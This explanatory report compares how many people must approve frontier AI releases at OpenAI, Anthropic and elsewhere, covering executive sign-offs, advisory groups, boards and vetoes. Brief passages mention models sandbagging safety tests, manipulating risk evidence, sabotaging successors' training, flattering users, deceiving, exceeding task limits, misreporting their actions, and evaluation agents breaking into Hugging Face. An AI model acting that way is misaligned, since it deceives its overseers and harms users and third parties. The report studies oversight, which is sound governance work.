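# How many people must agree before a frontier AI system is trained, released or given new permissions

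## What it means for several people to have to agree

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, together with the software through which it acts. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For every new model, someone at the company has to decide whether to train it, let staff use it and release it to the public, and what it may do once it is running. Governments sometimes have a say too. For example, the United States designates certain models with advanced cyber capabilities as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409.

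Under most of the leading companies' published rules, one or two executives, or an executive group of unstated size, make the final decision. Other people advise, and a board can sometimes reverse the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies. One of them, the Korean firm Naver, is an exception because its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision.

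### Four decisions, and what each makes hard to undo

A training run uses computing power and money, and it produces a new file of numbers, the model's weights. The company can stop the run or delete the file, but it can do nothing about a copy that someone has already stolen. The decision to train is also separate from the decision to release and comes well before it. OpenAI treated it that way in August 2026, when it paused training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. With the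 right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development, even if the company never sells it.

Internal use means running a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It may not be the easiest of the four decisions to reverse, even though the company owns every machine involved. According to Anthropic, a model that does much of a laboratory's work could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence used to judge their safety. Such sabotage becomes irreversible mainly when nobody notices it, because then nobody would think to switch the model off.

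A company can withdraw a publicly released model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that publishing the weights may also let people remove the safeguards.

A permission lets a running AI system do something, such as use a tool, access a network or an account, or spend up to a set limit. An administrator can cancel a permission in seconds, but cancelling it does not reverse a payment the system has already made.

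These decisions overlap. OpenAI can treat a significant new feature, or the release of weights for an existing model, as a new deployment that needs its own review, so an earlier approval does not cover every later change. The number of people who must agree can also vary from one decision to the next. For models that have reached certain capability levels, Google DeepMind has an internal "governance function" judge the remaining risk before a release, and in some cases before high-risk internal use, but does not require this for further development.

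### One yes in a room of nine

At Northmere, an invented company, a safety group of six studies a model's test results and makes a recommendation about its release. The chief executive then decides whether to release it. The eight-member board can reverse that decision by majority vote.

An approval, or sign-off, is a consent that a decision legally, contractually or technically needs before it can go ahead. Northmere's rule requires only one approval, the chief executive's. That also makes the chief executive the final decision-maker, the person or body whose yes settles the matter unless someone else reverses it. The six members of the safety group are advisers, so the chief executive must hear them but may decide against their advice. The board has a power to reverse, meaning it can undo a decision already made. Nobody at Northmere has a veto, which is a power to stop a decision before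 it takes effect.

Suppose nine people attend the release meeting: the chief executive, the six members of the safety group, and two directors who have come to listen. The rule requires only the chief executive's approval, so the model can be released even if the other eight object. An outsider who reads nine names in the minutes might well conclude that all nine agreed.

Three days later the board meets. Five of the eight directors must vote against the release to reverse it, so a four-four split leaves the model released. If five do and the model runs on Northmere's servers, engineers turn it off, and the company has three days of use to worry about. If Northmere published the weights, the vote changes almost nothing, even though the board has the same formal power.

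Approval and veto are easy to confuse because withholding a required approval also blocks a decision, but they differ in what happens when a person does nothing. A release waits for an approver who is on a plane or has not opened the file, but it goes ahead if a veto holder is in the same position. A veto is therefore only as useful as the warning its holder gets, and a director who receives a two-hundred-page risk assessment the evening before launch has little chance to use one.

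"Oversight" is vaguer than any of these terms. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI announced that its leaders would brief a board committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board would exercise oversight. A body with oversight may be able to veto a decision, reverse it, or only be briefed on it, so one has to check which power it has.

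Northmere could make a small change to its rule so that the chief executive may release a model only if at least four of the six members of the safety group also approve. This would add a k-of-n rule, under which at least k of n named people must approve; here k is four and n is six. The same nine people would still meet, but a release would need five approvals.

Each extra yes that a rule requires makes it harder to wrongly approve a dangerous action but easier to wrongly refuse a safe and useful one. Under Northmere's new rule, three nervous members of the safety group can hold back a good model, perhaps one that would have helped hospitals or found security flaws before criminals did.

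### Counting the consents

Four questions establish how many people really have to agree.

1. How many people must say yes?
2. How many can say no in time?
3. Who appoints these people, and who can remove them?
4. Who can change or suspend the rule?

Under Northmere's original rule, the answer to the first question is one, and the answer to the second is nobody apart from the chief executive. The third question matters more once the safety group gets its vote. If the chief executive picks all six members and can replace them at will, the five yeses come closer to being one person's decision. They probably still provide some check, because replacing people takes time and leaves a record, and a member may resign in public protest. Answering only the first question would miss this problem.

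The fourth question matters in practice because companies often rewrite these rules. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections before a model reached the next level of capability. Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. Other changes were small, and at least one added a check. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

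It can take more people to change a rule than to apply it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the safety group recommends and the company's leadership decides, both for changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and for releases. If a rule requires only one person's approval, and that person can also amend the rule, it constrains them less than its wording suggests.

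Anthropic may decide to go ahead partly on the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the company's board and Trust must both approve the risk report. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, presumably including what counts as "a major role". If so, the officer, whose own approval is already required, also decides whether the board and Trust must approve.

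### Rules on paper and locks in software

The Northmere rules described so far exist only on paper. Paper rules work through contracts, law, habit and the fear of being found out, and much of the time that is enough. But suppose the chief executive tells an engineer to publish the weights without waiting for the safety group, and the engineer does it. An inquiry could later hold them both to account for breaking the rule, but the weights would already be public.

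Multi-party authorization is a technical control that blocks an action until one or more other people approve it. For example, when an engineer requests access to model weights, the system holds the request until a colleague, logged in under their own name, reviews the reason and approves or declines. In security plans from October 2024, Anthropic described such a control for model weights, with a prompt on a hardware device, a justification, an employee's approval, and access that is temporary and as narrow as possible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes multi-party approval among its controls on access to unreleased weights.

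Both companies use software to restrict access to the model weights, but neither describes a similar restriction on the decision to release the model. The result is a little odd, because an engineer may need a colleague's consent to open the weights, while a written policy governs an executive's decision to offer the model to millions of people.

The four questions still apply when software enforces the approvals. If the system's administrator can add an approver or switch off the check, only one person's consent is actually needed. The system also verifies only which accounts approved, so a colleague who clicks "approve" on every request without thinking about it still satisfies the check.

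### Three dangers

The simplest danger is an honest mistake. Northmere's chief executive reads the test results carefully and wrongly concludes that the safeguards will hold. Even an adviser with no power can help, because a chief executive who wants to get the decision right will listen to someone who has spotted the mistake. Requiring a second person's approval helps more, because it also works when the chief executive is too tired or too attached to the product to listen.

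Advice cannot stop a decision-maker who ignores it, and a written rule works against someone willing to break it only if other people refuse to go along. A software lock that the decision-maker cannot open alone does not depend on their refusal. For AI able to automate the work of leading research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the internal rules on use. This is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic has not unconditionally committed to following it.

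Approvers can also all be wrong together, even when everyone is sincere and follows the rules. A common-cause error is a mistake that misleads several approvers at once because it has one source. For example, Northmere's chief executive, its six advisers and its eight directors all rely on one set of test results. If the tests are faulty, all fifteen people will make the same mistake, and a sixteenth person reading the same results will not catch it.

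With AI, that source can be the model itself. OpenAI lists "sandbagging" among the capabilities it studies, meaning that a model undermines a safety test by behaving differently in it than in real conditions. Anthropic considers a time when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence in it. Everyone who relies on that assessment to approve a decision could then be deceived, even if they are all careful and honest.

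Independent approvers help against this danger because they have no shared evidence, superior or incentives to lead them into the same mistakes. Few groups of colleagues are fully independent. Northmere's six advisers read the same report, work for the same chief executive and may well own shares that rise on launch day. A seventh adviser in the same position would add little protection. An outsider who could run fresh tests, and whose pay did not depend on the answer, would have a better chance of finding what the six had missed.

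## Who makes the final release decision inside AI companies

At OpenAI, one person's approval is enough to release a frontier model, while Anthropic normally requires two people's. Many more people test the model and write and debate reports about it, and some of them presumably know its dangers better than the executives do. Both companies' written rules usually allow the executives to release it without these people's agreement.

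### One approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's rule on who governs deployment is in Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, still refers readers to Appendix B for these details, so the 2025 rule appears to stand.

Appendix B gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release a model and accepts any risk that remains after the safeguards. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Appendix B sets no qualifications for the designated person and doesn't require the chief executive to make any decision personally.

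The main adviser is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as an internal, cross-functional group of its leaders. It does not review every launch, because the framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability and no earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

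When a release falls under the framework, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. One "High" threshold is the ability to give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If the automated tests are inconclusive, the group can ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out the dangerous capability.

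A model that crosses the threshold needs a Safeguards Report as well. In it, staff set out how the harm could come about, what should prevent it, how well those protections work and how much risk is left. The group then has three possible findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it recommends release.
2. It wants further tests of the safeguards before it decides.
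3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different conditions for the release, or more or better safeguards.

The list does not include an outright "do not release this model", although the third finding comes close because it means the model should not be released as planned. The group is also supposed to aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk.

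All three findings go to the chief executive or the designated person, who may accept or reject them. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation because, according to Appendix B, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". When a launch has to wait for advisers to report, they often gain an informal veto, since they can delay it by asking for more tests. OpenAI's rule prevents this. If the group asked for another month of testing, the chief executive could release the model without waiting.

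When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. It also approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. These powers determine what gets reviewed, and they may matter more than the group's recommendation, because nobody has to write a Safeguards Report for a model that falls outside the framework. The chief executive still decides what happens after the review.

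Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine fresh perspectives with continuity, but it also lets a chief executive replace the whole group within a year without dismissing anyone. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. If the members are split, the recommendation to the chief executive may therefore reflect the judgement of one person chosen by the chief executive or a designate.

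OpenAI also has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, perhaps because researchers have learned something new about a model's safety. The company can then ask the group to process a report urgently while the chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The same person still makes the final decision. The company has a separate response plan for incidents more generally. Automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or a press report may alert the company, and response teams then investigate and, if necessary, contain the problem.

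Company policy formally limits the chief executive's power to release a model. OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. However, the person who wants to know whether the model can launch also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor did, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and a false public acknowledgement would be embarrassing, but none of them requires anyone else's approval.

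At OpenAI, therefore, only one person must agree to a release. Nobody else in management can stop it in time. The same person appoints the principal advisers, and changes to the framework go through the same process as a release.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's current rule is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed that version as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

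The central document at Anthropic is the Risk Report. Company experts draft it, assessing how Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe and how well the protections work. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or deploy based on it.

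Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the officer to approve a release, so either can presumably block one. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, such as a casting vote for the chief executive. If either can block a release, the officer has a power that nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. A chief executive who wanted to go ahead over the officer's objection would have to persuade the officer, find a new one, or get the board to change the rule.

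How much that matters depends on who can replace the officer. The policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff" but does not say who designates them. According to AI Productivity, a website that covers AI tools, Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as the officer when Anthropic revised its policy after the first year. Both are co-founders, and Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer.

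A co-founder is probably a better check on a chief executive than an ordinary manager, because he has his own standing and his removal would be news. But he is much less independent of the company than of its chief executive. A chief science officer has helped to build the models he is judging, and a co-founder would normally gain a great deal from their success. He might well stop a reckless chief executive, but it is less clear that he would notice a mistake that everyone at the top of Anthropic was inclined to make.

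The officer also has an unusual number of jobs: approving decisions, helping to write and interpret the policy, reviewing major contracts and handling reports of violations. Anthropic has addressed the most obvious conflict, which is that the officer could end up handling a report about their own conduct. At least one board member receives any such report, and staff can also take reports of any violation to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer.

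### What changed in the newer policy

The same two people already made the decision under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, but the procedure around their decision has since changed.

Advisers have a better chance of being heard under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, where internal comments are a standard step before approval and the two executives receive them along with the report. Under the older policy, Anthropic generally collected expert feedback to improve its future methods, and the executives would "likely" ask for it before deciding a high-stakes issue.

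Another change goes in the opposite direction, because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have lost a guaranteed chance to object before the company goes ahead. Under version 2.2, if the two executives decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with both bodies first. Now they share them "promptly" after approving the Risk Report. The number of required approvals has not changed.

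The third change, from reports on particular models to a periodic report covering many, is harder to assess. Version 2.2 tied the decision to a Capability Report, which staff wrote when a model needed comprehensive testing and which went to both executives. The Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and comes out every three to six months. Anthropic says it will not publish one with each new release, but if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

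The procedure that requires both executives' approval refers to Risk Reports, while a separate clause makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Read literally, the policy clearly requires the officer's approval for a release between reports, but it is less explicit about the chief executive's. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable* describes the officer alone as making the final determination, but it looks like a machine-written summary and is weak evidence. The ambiguity may not matter in practice, because it is hard to imagine Anthropic launching its most capable model against the chief executive's wishes. Still, the policy should make clear how many people must approve these releases.

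Anthropic's executives approve the Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Within a week of giving it to them, Anthropic sends the report to formal outside reviewers and asks for their public comments within 30 days. Their criticism will usually arrive too late to affect the decision at hand, unless the executives have also consulted them informally, but it can shape the next decision or make the company regret the last one. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust do theirs.

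A more unusual adviser is one of Anthropic's own AI models, which are called Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An AI reviewer may well catch an inconsistency that tired people have missed. But a Claude model comes from the same company, and probably from much the same training methods, as the models under assessment, so a favourable review from it should add little confidence that those methods have not gone wrong.

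Executives can also restrict a release instead of approving or refusing it outright. Anthropic released one new model in two forms in 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. OpenAI's advisers have a similar option in their third finding, which lets them recommend different conditions instead of a refusal. An executive who worries about a model therefore does not have to give up the whole launch. But executives must also choose the partners and the safeguards, and outsiders can learn little from a list of approvals about how well they chose.

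### The two companies' rules compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | One: the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Normally two: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust must also approve if the risks from other developers' models play a major role in the case |
| Advisers | The Safety Advisory Group, which may ask outside experts for opinions | Internal experts, other staff who comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders |
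| Who appoints the advisers | The chief executive or the designated person | No stated rule for internal advisers. The company selects formal outside reviewers, and the Trust must approve them |
| Emergency route | Urgent review by the group, with the same final decision-maker | No separate route in version 3.4 |
| Who can amend the rule | The chief executive or the designated person, after the group's recommendation | The board, after the chief executive and the officer propose a change and the board consults the Trust |

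Google DeepMind, with its "governance function", and Naver, with its board, divide the work differently.

Anthropic's policy used to include more emergency commitments than the emergency row shows. In version 2.2, the company promised to develop procedures for security incidents and severe failures of a model's safeguards, and to run exercises. The governance section of version 3.4 no longer includes that promise, though the company may still have such procedures. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

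Several people at OpenAI may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, including the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the Safety Advisory Group. The legal department runs the process, and important changes go to a board committee for oversight. But the rule on who approves a release is in a separate document. Leadership decides on changes to that document, so the amendment process for the framework does not apply to it.

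### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The public rarely learns that a company released a model despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI described one such release of its own in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

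Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test that specifically measured sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. Three days after the release, it began to roll the update back, and it later called the launch decision wrong.

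This decision probably did not fall to the Safety Advisory Group, because sycophancy is not one of the three areas that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks. The testers were informal advisers without a veto, so they could be overruled. They also could not say exactly what was wrong, and a vague worry is easy to set aside when the data suggests that users are happy.

The two favourable results were also less independent than they looked. The standard evaluations did not test for flattery, and the user trial was poorly suited to finding it because a model can please people in a short trial by flattering them. A second executive who read the same results might easily have approved the update too. A rule that gave weight to the testers' judgement could have stopped the release, as could a test for the fault they had partly noticed.

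OpenAI's remedy went some way towards such a rule. The company said that it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. This did not give the testers a veto, so someone still has to decide whether their unease is serious enough to block a launch.

The case is a good illustration but weak evidence of how reliable testers' warnings are. It became public because the testers turned out to be right. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers have had a similar feeling about an update that then caused no trouble, so outsiders cannot estimate the downside of giving them a veto.

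### The case for one accountable person

The strongest reason to leave the decision to one person, such as the chief executive, is that everyone then knows whom to blame. If seven people must sign, each can assume that the other six have read the difficult part of the report, and each can blame the others after a disaster. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in October, saying among other things that it had held its Mythos model back for four months.

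A single decision-maker can also act fast, which matters most when something has to stop. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, put the delay at six weeks and quoted Amodei as saying that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under Anthropic's policy he would not have needed the officer's agreement, because a Risk Report needs both approvals and he could hold up the releases that depend on it by withholding his own.

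Having advisers without a vote also has advantages. A tester might hesitate to mention a faint suspicion if their objection automatically cancelled a launch. Being wrong matters less when the objection is only advice. OpenAI's rule against filibusters protects the company from a group that never finishes its review, which is a danger because no test can prove that a model is safe.

These are good arguments, but the one about speed only supports letting one person stop a release quickly, not letting one person start one. A six-week delay costs money and withholds a useful product, but the company can end it at any time, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. A company can therefore require several people to all approve a release, so that any one of them can block it. Anthropic's rule for its two executives has roughly this form.

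A chief executive's responsibility for a release means little unless somebody can impose a consequence, and for the worst harms the consequence would come after the damage. Before the release, the people best placed to challenge the chief executive are the advisers, and at OpenAI the chief executive or a designate appoints them. This can affect their advice even if nobody threatens them. A chief executive naturally appoints people whose judgement he respects, and they are likely to see things much as he does. Members who hope to be reappointed for another year may object only in the cases that seem most important. After the chief executive has overruled them a few times, they may start to recommend what they think he will accept.

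Their advice still matters because other employees can learn what it was. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored a clear warning should therefore expect colleagues to find out. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. They cannot veto anything, but they can ask awkward questions, complain to the board, or leave.

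That last possibility may have some force. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that competitors take an interest in a practice once a few candidates have turned them down over it. If he is right, overruling the safety staff in front of hundreds of their colleagues would make recruiting harder. He is not a neutral source on his own company, and he concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom "is very real". He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Even if all of this is true, it is a reason to trust the current chief executive, while the rule will also apply to the next one and to anyone OpenAI's chief executive designates.

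OpenAI could give the group more power than pure advice through a simpler measure than a full veto. The company already says it will document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and will publish its reasoning for major releases. It could also require the chief executive to explain in writing any decision to release a model against the group's recommendation, and to wait a few days before the launch. The chief executive would still decide, but could no longer overrule the group without anyone noticing, and the board would have time to read the explanation before the launch.

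## Who can stop a release after the executives have agreed

At OpenAI, a committee of directors from the nonprofit that controls the company can stop a release the chief executive has approved. At Anthropic, nobody outside management has a comparable general power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that would take longer than most launches. Since autumn 2026, both companies have let outside evaluators work inside them and publish their findings.

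| Body | Can it block a release beforehand? | Can it undo a release? | Whom does it appoint? | What does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Probably, by requiring a halt or new safeguards | Nobody | Its chair receives whatever the company's directors receive |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Yes, at least through the committee | Yes | The company's directors | Whatever the committee and management report |
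| Anthropic's board | Only if the risks from other developers' models play a major role in the case | Yes, through its ordinary authority over management | The chief executive | The Risk Reports, after the executives approve them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only in the same special case | No | Directors, up to a majority | The Risk Reports and regular briefings |
| Embedded outside evaluators | No | No | Nobody | Whatever their agreement with the company covers |

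### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee, which OpenAI announced on 28 May 2024, could at first only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman was also chief executive, so he was helping to review his own management. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, while Altman was still a member.

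That September, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. But OpenAI said that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", as Peters reported for The Verge. This left unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself or only together with a board that included Altman.

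Two agreements in October 2025 removed most of the doubt about whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, partly to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power.

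The committee may stop a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it, so it does not have to show that a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. A committee with this power could have held back the flattering GPT-4o update if someone had told its members about the testers' doubts.

The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, so those actions would need the committee's consent as well as the chief executive's. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't mention this right because OpenAI wrote it six months before the agreements. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, but these powers are weaker than a veto.

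The attorneys general have no vote on releases. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need his consent to each change. He still has some leverage because neither side can end the memorandum alone and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about it.

### How many members must agree

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary gives a voting rule. The memorandum refers to a written decision of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, was still asking OpenAI to publish that decision and the language of the approval contract. Outsiders therefore do not know how many committee members must agree.

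By default under Delaware law, a board committee needs a majority of its members to hold a meeting and a majority of those present to make a decision. OpenAI's committee had four members in November 2025, so under this default three could hold a meeting and two of them could make the decision. OpenAI may well have adopted a stricter rule.

A two-to-two tie would hold up a release that needs the committee's approval, but would let the release go ahead if the committee has to vote to halt it. The memorandum supports both readings, since it mentions an approval right in one paragraph and an authority to halt releases in another. The approval right is supposed to be "consistent with current practice". A description of that practice would settle the question, but OpenAI has not given one.

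In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, from the model line whose training it had paused in August. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has final authority over new releases. If so, the committee cleared Astra, or at least chose not to stop it. This inference from the committee's powers doesn't show who voted for the release or on what conditions.

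The same month, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

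Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director who believes this will probably ask harder questions than most and be more willing to vote no. But with five members present and a majority rule, Christiano would need two others to vote with him.

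### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used its power, according to the interview as published by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Six months later he answered the question as a witness in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that it had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

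So the committee does more than receive briefings. Kolter's testimony does not show that it has ever stopped a release permanently, though, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback is encouraging, but it also means that the veto has not been tested in a hard case. A chief executive who would easily accept a two-week delay might behave differently if the committee blocked a model the company needed for next year's revenue.

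OpenAI's best-known cancellation came on 28 September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. It had also failed to tell people about things it had or had not done (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

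There is no good public evidence that the committee was involved in dropping the model, so the decision can't be clearly credited to the committee. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. The committee may have objected in private, or management may have expected it to object and acted first. Management could also have dropped the model without asking anyone.

### A veto without a staff

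The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's coverage of the trial for The Verge, but they work for the company, under the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. If their tests are faulty, or if managers leave a worrying result out of a briefing, the committee will probably make the same mistake as the chief executive.

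A security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 happened before directors had anything to vote on. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of its own evaluations, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The company has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A veto on public release would not have helped, because the evaluation took place inside the company.

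The directors' independence is another concern. Before Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Under the company's charter, directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That is a good rule, but it is hard to follow for directors who also have to think about the company's revenue.

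In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier identify five choices a company must make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. OpenAI's committee now does fairly well on legal structure, because it belongs to a separate nonprofit, and its decisions are binding. It looks weakest on resources.

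Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter and the committee, but thought the agreements might turn out to be just words on paper. By September 2026 he had co-signed the coalition's report, which credits the committee with the two delays but warns that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs. An obvious remedy would be to give the committee a few technical staff of its own whom the chief executive could not dismiss. The memorandum already requires the company to provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

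### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust works more slowly, by electing directors. Its small group of trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that gives them this power. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the number of directors they elect would rise in stages from one to three out of five, a majority. In 2025 they elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

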